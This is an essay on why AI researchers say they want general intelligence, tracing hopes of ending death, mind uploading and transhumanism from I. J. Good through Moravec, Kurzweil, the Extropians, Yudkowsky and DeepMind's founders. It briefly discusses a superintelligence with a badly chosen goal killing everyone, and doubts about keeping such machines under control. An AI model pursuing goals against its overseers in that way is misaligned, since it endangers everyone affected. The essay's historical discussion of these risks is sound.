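# Why AI researchers say they want general intelligence: ending death, ending suffering and going beyond the human condition

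## What hopes are at issue, and how can we know a researcher's motives?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people across most or all intellectual work. Several large companies are trying to build it. Some of their founders and researchers, and some academics, say they hope it will cure disease, stop people from ageing and dying, end suffering, or bring about minds greater than human ones.

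The hopes differ a good deal from speaker to speaker. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event in November 2026 of "death becoming a choice". According to Jornal 24 Horas' *IA poderá ‘tornar a morte uma escolha’, prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026), he expected that to take some time but promised major progress against disease within eighteen months. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had said in September that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026).

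In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton instead called the arrival of designed intelligence a major transition in the universe, from a world of things that replicate to one of things that somebody designs. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, the company he more recently co-founded to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

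### Four aims

Speakers often fail to distinguish four aims: curing disease, ending ageing and death, abolishing suffering, and becoming or making something more than human. Curing disease is the most familiar, and nobody needs an unusual view of human nature to want a cure for Alzheimer's. Amodei's forecast is also limited, since it covers "most" diseases and describes AI that "helps". If doctors could cure most diseases, people would still grow old, unless ageing itself counts as a disease, as some campaigners say it does. A speaker who shares that view and promises to cure "all disease" is also making a promise about mortality.

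A more ambitious hope is to end ageing and death. Life extension means lengthening human life well beyond its present span, chiefly by slowing or reversing ageing. In remarks collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimates that a person who lives through a year today uses up a year of life expectancy but, if diligent, gets back as much as four months from medical progress, for a net loss of about eight months. By around 2032, he expects progress to give back twelve months a year, and after that more than twelve. He calls the break-even point "longevity escape velocity", but adds that it "won't guarantee immortality". Life expectancy is an average, and a person with centuries of it can still die in a car crash tomorrow.

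Ending ageing would therefore achieve only part of this aim, and people who want to escape death altogether usually look beyond medicine. Cryonics preserves a person at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that better technology will later revive them. Mind uploading is a proposal to copy or transfer a person's mind from their brain to a computer, so that the mind would no longer depend on a body. It is open to dispute whether this is possible and whether the copy would be the same person.

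Abolishing suffering is a separate aim from extending life, because people can suffer a lot or very little however long they live. Much suffering comes from grief, poverty or loneliness, which drug companies don't treat as diseases. Some people who want to abolish suffering also want to relieve that of animals. People can easily lose sight of the difference between the two aims when they speak. Brockman, for example, put "we all suffer" and the idea of death as a choice into a single sentence.

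Another hope is to become, or to make, something more than human. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and fixed mental ability. Its followers often expect a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, and a singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says he expects that by 2045 people will be able to multiply their intelligence many millions of times. He expects humans to advance along with AI, whereas successionists think it acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place as the leading form of intelligence.

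A person can hold any one of these aims without the rest. Kurzweil holds several, and discussed immortality, uploading and the merger of humans with machines in a single conversation, StarTalk's *Could We Someday Live Forever?*. The transition that Sutton describes would be just as momentous if it cured no one and extended no one's life. Death could become a choice without anyone becoming more intelligent. Some of the most important people in the field started with none of these four aims. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on artificial neural networks underlies today's systems, told Zhao in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that his mission was "always to understand how the brain learns", and described the technology as a kind of side effect.

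We can't tell from the term AGI which aim a researcher has in mind. Wang's introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated) traces the name of the AGI research field to a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling in 2001 and published in 2006. They and their colleagues wanted a word for the original ambition of AI, after most AI research had turned to narrow problems. They did not agree on what they were building. Some projects try to reproduce the structure of the brain, others the problem-solving abilities of a person, and others an abstract standard of rational action. Many people now take "general" to mean that a system can solve every problem humans can solve, while Wang and Goertzel meant a system with the potential to learn any domain, given suitable experience.

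These differences matter when judging a researcher's motives. Someone who wants cures needs a machine that can do a biologist's work and has no reason to care whether the machine resembles a brain, but someone who wants to understand or upload a mind may care a great deal.

### Motives and the reasons people give

A private motive is whatever actually moves a person to act. Nobody else can observe it directly, and there may be no single thing to observe. The sociologists Lamont and Swidler (2014) point out in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* that research has to settle case by case whether people have one deep and fairly unified set of values or several contradictory motivations that prevail at different moments. Contradictory motivations seem likely in the AI laboratories. Jasmine Sun, a writer who has interviewed researchers there off the record,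 described their reasons for doing this work on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Many spoke of an end to all disease and of immortality. Others said that somebody was going to build the technology anyway, so they might as well help it go better. A good many, Sun found, also wanted a financial stake in the future, and one researcher could easily have all of these motives.

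The reasons researchers give in public are not the same as their motives, because they are speaking to an audience. They may give honest reasons and still leave out others.

A mission statement is even less direct evidence of a researcher's motives. Founders, boards and lawyers settle its wording, often years before most of the staff arrive, and they use it to recruit employees and reassure investors and regulators. It is evidence of what the organisation has publicly committed to, but its engineers may have joined for different reasons, such as the salary or the hope of defeating death.

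People also find justifications afterwards. When Lazarus, writing in the *Spectator*, asked Hinton about regrets, Hinton mentioned "the standard excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. He then offered a better defence, that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, and the risks distant and uncertain. That may well be what he used to believe, but it explains only why the work seemed permissible. His remark about the brain explains why he wanted to do it, and an interviewer who heard only the defence could mistake it for the motive. Hinton's departure from Google is a similar case. He called his reasons "complicated" when he talked to Lazarus, and started with his age and the growing difficulty of technical work. He told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75. Many people know his departure as a decision to speak freely about the dangers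 of AI.

Sociologists have a way of studying the motives people state. Max Weber, a founder of the discipline, understood a motive as the meaning that seems, to the person acting or to an observer, to be an adequate ground for the action. Campbell gives a short history of the idea in *Motive (Motivation)*. In 1940 the American sociologist C. Wright Mills changed the question in *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive*. He treated motives as words people use to account for their own conduct and explain other people's, rather than as inner causes that words merely report. Each social setting has a vocabulary of motive, the stock of such words that its members will accept. A surgeon can tell a patient's family that she operates to save lives. She would hardly tell them that she likes the money, though she might tell a colleague, and she could be sincere both times.

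On this view, a stated reason is good evidence of what the speaker expects an audience to accept. Amodei has been unusually open about making that kind of judgement. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on the benefits of AI, he explained why he and Anthropic, the AI company he heads, had said so little about those benefits before. He did not want to sound like a propagandist, and he disliked how some company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thought that a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space exploration, made people take the claims less seriously. A reader cannot tell from this whether Amodei himself hopes for uploaded minds. If company leaders speak of cures far more often than of uploading, that may be because of what they expect audiences to accept rather than what they hope for.

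Researchers speak differently off the record, but convention still shapes what they say. They can talk to Sun about securing their own future, which they would never mention in a press release. Among friends, bravado may also be better received than earnestness. Sun's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that the more extreme remarks heard in San Francisco might be posturing and edgy humour. Sun partly agreed. She said the local talk of a "permanent underclass", a future class of people without work or capital, is in many ways a joke, and most people do not literally believe in it. Yet she had also met many young workers who sought jobs at AI laboratories because they feared ending up in it. A joke can therefore express a real worry, but other evidence is needed to tell whether it does.

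Mills also argued that people often ask themselves in advance how they would justify an action, and may drop it if they cannot think of an acceptable answer. So a vocabulary of motive can affect what people do even if it does not describe what they privately want. If "we are going to cure cancer" is a reason that recruits, investors and relatives accept, it makes some careers and investments easier to defend. *The Continuing Significance of Vocabularies of Motive for Symbolic Interactionist Thought* reviews later studies of how people use stated motives to avoid stigma and advance their goals.

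Campbell objects that by studying only the talk, sociologists came to treat human conduct as if it had no motives at all. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991), which gives his fuller argument, partly clears Mills himself of blame, because he had proposed a study of vocabularies that his successors never carried out. Campbell's objection applies to AI researchers too. It is useful to know which hopes an audience will applaud, but whether the prospect of escaping death has moved a particular person to build AI is Weber's question, and answering it requires other kinds of evidence as well.

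### What each kind of evidence can show

Sociologists disagree about how much they can learn from what people say. Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan, in *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), argued that what people say is often a poor predictor of what they do, and that interview and survey researchers routinely forget this. They called the mistake the "attitudinal fallacy" and recommended watching people in real situations. Lamont and Swidler replied that predicting behaviour is only one use of an interview. Interviews also reveal how people classify the world, what futures they imagine and what ideals they hold, all of which an observer may never see. Tavory (2020), summarising the replies in *Interviews and Inference*, says that talk is also a kind of action. Both sides have a point, and the futures AI researchers imagine are a large part of what we want to learn about them. An interview can establish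 that a researcher pictures a world without death, but not that this picture drew them into the field.

Memoirs and essays give a person's reasons at length and in their own words. The most valuable are early ones, written before the person had a company to promote or a reputation to protect, because they are harder to dismiss as marketing or hindsight. But people who write manifestos are not typical AI researchers, so these texts are a biased sample.

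Interviews let a researcher ask everybody the same question and compare the answers. Lamont matched French and American men by education and occupation before comparing how they judged other people. Sun took a looser approach, talking for about an hour each with friends, acquaintances and strangers at the leading laboratories. She regularly asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. She promised confidentiality, which probably made people more candid but also means that outsiders cannot check who said what. A sample of this sort also can't show what percentage of researchers hold a given view.

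Fieldwork, in which an observer spends a long time among a group, can reveal the gap between what people profess and how they behave when nobody is asking. But the observer sees only the people who happened to let them in. Lamont and Swidler mention a well-known study of two groups of young men, one black and one white, and ask what its author would have concluded after meeting a different pair of groups. The same worry applies to a writer who gets to know the AI field through San Francisco parties. Lamont and Swidler also reject the idea that observing a situation is enough to know why the people in it acted as they did. For example, an observer can watch a programmer work until midnight without learning the reason.

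Measuring how common a hope is requires a survey with a sound sample. Surveys offer fixed answers to fixed questions, so the results depend heavily on wording. A researcher who ticks "curing disease" as a benefit of AI has not said that this is why they work on it. People also adjust their answers to suit the occasion. Lamont and Swidler cite research in Africa in which women exaggerated their poverty and men exaggerated their wealth. An AI researcher talking to a stranger might similarly overstate noble aims or play down unusual ones.

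Many people trust spending more than words as evidence of motive, because it shows what a person or company will give up for an aim. But the same spending can fit different motives. A company that pays for drug discovery may want to cure people, to make money, or both. A small medical budget doesn't prove indifference either, since someone who believes that AGI will solve biology could sensibly put everything into computer chips.

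Some evidence fits none of these kinds. TechSpot reported that in October 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, claimed that many AI researchers had taken up smoking because they were so sure that AI would cure cancer. He called this a "mass psychosis social delusion". If true, this would be striking, because the researchers would be risking their health on that forecast. But it is an executive's story about unnamed people at other firms, and it is better evidence of Sankar's opinion of AI researchers than of their beliefs.

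## Where did the idea of escaping death through AI come from?

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published the best-known early argument for building a machine cleverer than people, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He did not promise that such a machine would lengthen anyone's life. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it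 under control".

jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, remarked after reading the rest of Good's paper that writers usually cite only that one paragraph. The paper opens with a different claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." jefftk takes Good to mean that people would otherwise kill themselves off, a common fear during the Cold War. Good was concerned with the death of the species, and he later changed his mind about how the machine would affect it. In a 1998 biographical note, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

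Still, later writers could take most of their argument from Good. Research on ageing is an intellectual activity, so if a machine can outdo people at every intellectual activity, someone who wants to stop ageing may do better to build the machine than to study biology. Good did not draw that inference himself. He did write that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, and most of the people who later drew the inference had grown up on science fiction.

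### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, predicted when intelligent machines would arrive and described how his readers could take part in what followed. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article he adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, began with the retina, the part of the nervous system that researchers understood best. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each about ten times a second. A computer-vision program needed at least 100 instructions to work out one signal, so a computer doing the retina's job would have to carry out at least a billion instructions a second (1,000,000 × 10 × 100).

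The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise and estimated that matching the brain would require ten trillion instructions a second. The fastest supercomputer of the day was 10,000 times too slow, and a desktop computer was about a million times too slow. But since the start of the twentieth century, the computing power a dollar could buy had grown a thousandfold every twenty years. He therefore expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer to do so in forty.

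The compromise factor is a guess, but on a curve that steep, an estimate that is ten times too low delays the date by less than seven years. Software was the bigger gap. Moravec thought the artificial neural networks of the 1980s worked best on simple tasks, like the conditioned learning of slugs, and he expected faster progress from robots that acquired animals' abilities a few at a time.

Moravec proposed that people move into machines so that they could keep up with machines, a move that would also protect them against death. In *After Life* he assumed that medicine would extend the lives of some people then alive anyway, and he looked forward to "a few eons of exploring the universe". But he worried that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) had already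 called it an "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area, and had offered the transfer of minds into computers as the solution.

Moravec's other accounts suggest other motives, most of them older than the forecast. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from the early 1990s, he traced the idea of building an intelligent machine to the science fiction he read at about ten, above all a novel by A. E. van Vogt in which a giant thinking computer oversees a contest for social position. He also said that as a child he was "very disappointed to realize that I wasn't a robot". In April 2026, after many years of silence, he gave an interview to *New York* magazine, which Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) retold for Chinese readers. He said that a quarrel about computing power had done more than anything else to make him write for the public.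 John McCarthy, his doctoral supervisor and one of the founders of AI, insisted that a 1960s mainframe running a million instructions a second could reach human-level intelligence with the right program. Moravec estimated that it was ten million times too slow.

Nobody, including Moravec, can rank these motives with much confidence forty years later, but fear of dying does not appear in any of the accounts. In a 1995 *Wired* article that Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he complained that people have a "Stone Age brain" but live in cities of millions of strangers. He proposed speeding up human evolution until it caught up with technology.

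### Moving a mind into a computer

*Mind Children* is famous in large part for an imaginary operation. The patient lies awake, with only the skull numbed, beside a computer that is as powerful as a brain but has no program to run. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand on the surface of the brain. The hand is full of microscopic instruments, and a cable connects it to the computer. Magnetic resonance measurements produce a three-dimensional chemical map of the top few millimetres, while arrays of antennas detect the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough understanding of human brain structure to write a program that models the scanned layer.

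The program then runs alongside the living tissue with the same inputs, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly. The patient tests the result by holding down a button, which makes electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the real neurons and send out the simulation's signals instead. They should notice no difference when they press or release it. Once they are satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue, which no longer has any effect, and removes it by suction. The hand then moves down a fraction of a millimetre to the next layer.

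Eventually the skull is empty, though the patient has never lost consciousness or even a train of thought. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the old body convulses and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the surgeon has connected the computer to a new body in the style, colour and material of the patient's choice, and the patient opens their new eyes.

Moravec also described other routes in the 1986 essay. A person could wear a small computer through the prime of life while it learned to imitate them, and it would take over when they died. Or surgeons could cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and connect a computer to both cut ends. The computer would monitor the signals between the halves, learn to add its own, and gradually take over as the brain aged. The layer-by-layer operation is the one enthusiasts still name after him.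 In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, the surgeon has billions of tiny fingers that take the brain apart cell by cell.

Moravec wrote that uploaded people could think a thousand times faster by turning up a speed control, and could send themselves between planets by laser. They could also store a copy of themselves on something like magnetic tape. If an accident destroyed the machine they lived in, somebody could load the tape into a blank computer, and the restored person would lack only the experiences since the last copy. He thought permanent death would be "highly unlikely" with enough copies in enough places.

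All of this depended on knowledge of the brain that nobody had. *Pattern Identity*, a critical essay in The Anarchist Library, examines the evidence that anyone could upload a mind and finds that supporters offer a theory of personal identity. That theory concerns whether a faithful copy of a person would be that person, so even if it is correct, supporters still have to show that someone can make such a copy.

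### The pattern and the body

Somebody might accept that the operation would work exactly as described and still refuse it. In Moravec's strong version of their objection, however good the copying is, the result is a new person who wrongly believes they are the old one, and if the process destroys the original, it has killed them. The copy may go on to enjoy exploring the universe, but that does nothing for the person who died. Moravec called this view "body identity" because it ties a person to the matter that makes up a particular body.

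He argued instead for pattern identity, the view that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" and that the machinery supporting the process is incidental. On this view, a person survives if the process continues.

He argued for this with a device from science fiction, the matter transmitter. It scans a traveller, takes the body apart atom by atom and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate out of local atoms. On the body view the machine kills the traveller, while on the pattern view it transports them. The pattern view also implies that if two receivers pick up the signal, both of the people who step out are the traveller.

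That sounds absurd, and Moravec tried to make it less so by comparing a person to a message. He typed the sentence "I am not jelly", which passed from his brain through a keyboard and a lot of wire and ended up on paper in many copies of a book. He thought it most useful to say that there was only ever one message, and that it would survive until the last copy was gone and nobody remembered enough to reconstruct it. Unlike sentences, people change, so two copies of a person who go on living will diverge and, by Moravec's definition, become two people. Killing one copy the instant it arrives loses nothing the traveller might have done or thought, but killing it a year later is the murder of a unique human being.

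Most of the argument rests on that comparison between a person and a sentence. A sentence can exist in many places at once, and a library that loses one copy of a novel can buy another. The two sides disagree about whether the same is true of a person. Suppose a scanner copied a man without harming him, and he then learned that an attendant was about to shoot him. Moravec would tell him that he would lose only the few minutes since the scan, but the man would probably feel that he was about to lose everything. Moravec attributed this fear to an instinct left over from a past in which everybody had just one copy. But people would have evolved that instinct whether or not pattern identity is true, so his explanation does not show that the fear is mistaken.

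The body view has problems too. A living body replaces much of its material over the years, yet no one thinks the person has died. A defender can answer that the replacement is gradual and never creates a duplicate, which is why the slow operation persuades people who would never enter a matter transmitter. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) similarly distinguished replacing parts of the brain over time from scanning it and loading the result into a computer, and he was much more confident that a person would survive the gradual kind. A strict believer in pattern identity has no reason to prefer it, and Moravec offered the instant version as a convenience for the squeamish.

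The button is supposed to reassure the patient, but the simulation sends the rest of the brain the same signals that the tissue did, so the patient will report no difference whatever has happened to their experience. John Searle, a philosopher who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind, discussed a similar case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He suggested that as surgeons replaced a brain with silicon chips, the patient's awareness might shrink to nothing while their mouth went on saying that all was well. Functionalists, who think that a mind consists in what its parts do, deny that this could happen. No test from outside would settle the disagreement. This question is separate from the one about copies, because someone could think that the upload is conscious and still not think that it is them.

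Moravec did not claim that uploading would preserve a person for ever. At the end of the 1986 essay he argued that long-run survival requires change "in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep improving. An immortal can maintain only "a limited continuity over the short run". He expected minds to edit themselves and trade memories until each consisted mostly of other people's experiences. Death would remain but lose its poignancy. In *Uploading*, John Filiss, a hostile reader, quotes Moravec conceding in 1993 that a mind improved enough to compete could no longer count as human, and comments: "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." The jibe is partly fair. If the person is the pattern, and the pattern has to change beyond recognition, uploading only postpones the person's end. But the delay could be very long, and people already accept slow change in themselves.

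### Minsky and Kurzweil

Marvin Minsky, who shared many of Moravec's ideas, was as central to AI as anyone, having helped to found both the field and its laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American* in 1994, he put long life first and treated it as an engineering problem. Doctors would replace worn-out organs first and brains later. He cited estimates by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that people store no more than about two bits a second for any length of time. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held. Minsky argued that once engineers knew what the brain's parts do, they could eventually build substitutes for them, and people could then choose how long to live, even forever.

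Minsky had also asked audiences whether they wanted to live for centuries. Many did not, because they worried about boredom or felt that people ought to die to make room. He reported that his scientist friends had few such concerns, because they had so many problems to solve that they could use the time. Minsky chose both his friends and his audiences, so his account is worthless as a survey, but it helpfully connects the wish for a very long life to researchers' ordinary dislike of leaving a problem unfinished. The same dislike is behind Moravec's eons of exploring.

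Ray Kurzweil, already known for his music synthesisers and machines that read printed text aloud, brought these ideas to a mass audience. He called the coming break the "singularity", a term that was already decades old. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), an economist's 2005 review, recently reposted, traces the term to discussions between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, and credits Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, with popularising it. Moravec's 1986 essay also draws on Vinge, retelling Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which an old woman with advancing senility writes computer routines to replace each ability as she loses it, hoping to finish before she dies.

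According to Huxiu, Kurzweil's graphs of computing power owed a great deal to Moravec's. Kurzweil added a timetable for people already alive. *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), which he wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, describes three "bridges". Diet, exercise and supplements would keep a reader alive until biotechnology could slow ageing, and biotechnology would then keep them alive until AI and molecular machines could rebuild the body. A reader's survival could therefore depend on when AI arrived, and even a year's delay might be too long. Kurzweil acted as if he believed this, and for a time he took some two hundred pills a day.

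Kurzweil also hopes to bring back his father, Fredric, a conductor and composer who died of heart disease in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. He kept boxes of his father's letters, photographs, music and bills, and in the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) he says he hopes AI will one day use such records, along with DNA and the memories of people who knew Fredric, to recreate him. As a start, he and his daughter Amy have built a chatbot that answers in Fredric's own written words, which she describes in her graphic memoir *Artificial* (2023). Accepting the recreated person as Fredric would require an even looser test of identity than Moravec's. Moravec proposed copying a living brain, whereas Kurzweil would have to reconstruct a mind from traces that leave out most of what his father thought. Kurzweil has suggested that the result might be more like his father than his father would have been,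 had he lived.

Kurzweil took up AI before his father died, so grief cannot explain why he started, though it may explain what he came to want from AI. In 1965, five years before his father's death, he appeared on American television to play a piano piece that his computer had composed.

Critics soon grouped these writers together as a school. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* described a small and accomplished group who sought "immortal identity" without disease, death or unfulfilled desire, and who wholeheartedly advocated the end of humanity. The description fits Moravec better than Kurzweil, who expects humans to become more capable. In 1987, Moravec hoped that people would take pride in machines that call themselves "our descendants" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). Robert Geraci, a scholar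 of religion, reads both men as heirs to Jewish and Christian visions of a perfected world, and Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, likewise finds in their books a dream of leaving the mortal body.

### How the forecasts stand in 2026

Sceptics have long compared these predictions to fusion power, which always seems to be a few decades off. In Robot Books' 1998 *Interview with Hans Moravec*, the interviewer made this comparison, saying that ten years after *Mind Children*, human-level robots were still forty years away. Moravec replied that he now expected sufficient computing power by about 2025 rather than 2030. But he allowed ten years for each of four generations of robots, from lizard-like to human-like. He admitted that "left to me" human-like robots would take another forty years, which supported the interviewer's point. Quiggin makes the same joke about superhuman AI in the subtitle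 of his repost.

Kurzweil has kept the same date for human-level AI, 2029, since *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and his date for the singularity has stayed at 2045. In 1999 most researchers thought 2029 was far too early, but it no longer stands out. jefftk notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will begin in 2027.

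Kurzweil's forecasts for the body have held up less well than his forecasts for AI. In interviews around 2009, he predicted longevity escape velocity in about fifteen years, or around 2024. He now gives a date about eight years later than that. This matters to anyone who hopes AI will let them live forever, because fast progress in AI has so far not come with a comparable change in how long people live. Kurzweil would say that the progress in AI has to come first.

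Moravec, at 77, thinks that AI is developing broadly as he predicted. He told *New York* that he chats with ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship design. He also admitted a large mistake. He had expected people to write advanced AI in modules and specify every detail of its motives, and he had dismissed neural networks even though Geoffrey Hinton was working on them down the hall. Neural networks learn their abilities from data, and he doubts that people will be able to control them.

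He said that even in the 1990s he never expected to live long enough to be uploaded, and that he does not want it now because it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful. His reluctance is hard to reconcile with the 1986 essay, where he called such transfers "highly desirable". But his doubt about living long enough is consistent with his own calculations, in which he had estimated that a personal computer would match the power of a brain only when he was about eighty. He has a rare autoimmune disease that weakens his muscles and keeps him in a chair for most of the day. He says he does not know what happens after death.

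Others still hope to escape death through AI. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a recent dinner in Silicon Valley where the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload themselves instead. A guest paraphrased the remark, so the original wording may have been less striking.

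### The Extropians

The ideas spread from books to a movement through a magazine and an email list. Max More and Tom Bell, then graduate students in California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They coined the name as an opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Extropians favoured free markets, self-improvement, technology and very long lives, and a fair number signed up for cryonics. Max More later ran Alcor, one of the main cryonics providers.

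Cryonics gave these readers a practical interest in advanced machines, because a frozen person needs someone in the future who can repair a badly damaged brain, or read it and run it on a computer. *Extropy* regularly covered this second option, called uploading. The reference list in Filiss includes four of the magazine's pieces on uploading or related topics from 1992 to 1994, among them "Uploading Consciousness" by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer and advocate of cryonics, and Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace". In a third, published in 1994, the economist Robin Hanson considered what would happen if uploads came before other forms of AI. He argued that because anyone could copy an upload as cheaply as any other program, employers would copy the best workers and wages would fall towards the cost of running the computer.

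Several people who later shaped the debate about AI were on the mailing list. According to Huxiu, Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were among those who used early lists to discuss questions Moravec had raised, such as whether a machine could keep improving itself and how fast. Part of the archive survives. In *Re: Moravec article available*, Hanson (2000) replied to a message about a Moravec article that a member called Eliezer had cited. He quoted the section he especially liked, which says that an immortal cannot survive unchanged. *FYI:psychoceramics*, a review of another Moravec book forwarded to the list, reported that science-fiction readers found such ideas enchanting and that others found them terrifying. At least some Extropians, then, still wanted to survive through machines after thinking hard about what they would have to give up.

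### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, who had left school early and taught himself, was 17 when he put the first version of *Staring into the Singularity* online in 1996. He started from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years, and asked what would happen once AIs did the research. If each doubling takes two years of a researcher's working time, and the researchers run on the computers they are improving, the first doubling after AI matches people takes 24 months, the second 12 and the third 6. The sum 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 48, so speed would become infinite within four years. Physical limits would stop it well before then, and factories do not speed up when their designers think faster. But this reasoning explains why he expected the change to be abrupt when it came.

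In the version he finished revising in 2001, he complained of torture chambers, old age, hunger and a planet on which 150,000 people die every day. "I have had it with mortality," he wrote, and he thought a superintelligence could end all of it. He wrote this early and had no product to sell, and it is one of the plainest statements of the view that people should build AI to abolish death.

At that stage he wanted to get there as fast as possible, so in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two backers from the Extropian movement. He saw little need to worry about the machine's goals. He reasoned that if anything is truly right or worthwhile, a mind far cleverer than ours would discover it and act on it, and if nothing is, there is nothing to lose.

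He gave up this view in stages between about 2000 and 2003, and explained why in blog posts in 2008, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He first considered the possibility that there is no purpose every intelligent mind is bound to recognise. In that case the builders would have to give the machine good aims, and his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was a first attempt to say how. Later he came to see intelligence as the power to steer the future towards a goal. On this view, greater intelligence improves the steering without changing the goal, so a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would be lethal to everyone, including those who had hoped it would save them. The institute turned to making AI safe, and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

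Yudkowsky changed his mind about how to end death, but he still wanted to end it. When his brother Yehuda died in November 2004, aged 19, he wrote an essay about it and sent it to friends and mailing lists. He used to say that he had four living grandparents and intended to still have all four when the last star in the galaxy burned out. Now, even if humanity reached the singularity, one of the people he loved would not be there. He attacked both religious consolation and the habit of making excuses for death, and repeated the figure of 150,000 deaths a day. He welcomed a colleague's condolence, "We shall have to work faster," although he had believed for some time that a hurried superintelligence could kill everybody.

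Those two beliefs conflict, and Bostrom tried to weigh them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that if future people count as much as present ones, reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people could live in the future. But speed matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since most of them will die of old age if the technology comes late. Safety matters too, because a disaster would also kill them. Transhumanists who agree about death, superintelligence and the danger could therefore still disagree about whether to hurry.

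### From mailing lists to DeepMind

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who went into AI, did not want to slow its development. He helped give the AGI field its name, started its regular conferences and worked for a while as the Singularity Institute's director of research. He is an open transhumanist. His *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) includes a list of convictions, written largely by Giulio Prisco, one of which is that uploading will allow an indefinite lifespan to anyone who chooses to leave biology behind. Goertzel also worked on ageing through his company Biomind, which applied machine learning to genetic data, including data on fruit flies bred for long life. Few early AGI researchers did work that so closely matched what they said about death.

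Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked for Goertzel at a start-up called Webmind, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to him. In 2023 Legg told Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to expect human-level AI by about 2028 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2001. He was persuaded by the argument about exponential growth in computing power and data, which a reader can accept without being interested in uploading minds or bringing back a dead father.

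His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), supports that reading. It builds on a definition he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is the sum of the rewards it would earn in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. The mathematics is the same whatever the intelligence is for. However, in a 2011 interview for LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky had founded, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

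In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, had met Legg while both were doing neuroscience research at University College London. Suleyman had worked in charities and public policy. The company set out to build general intelligence when few academics would use the term. Investors found it hard to value Hassabis's plan, which was to solve intelligence first and use it to solve everything else. The plan is close to Good's argument of 1965.

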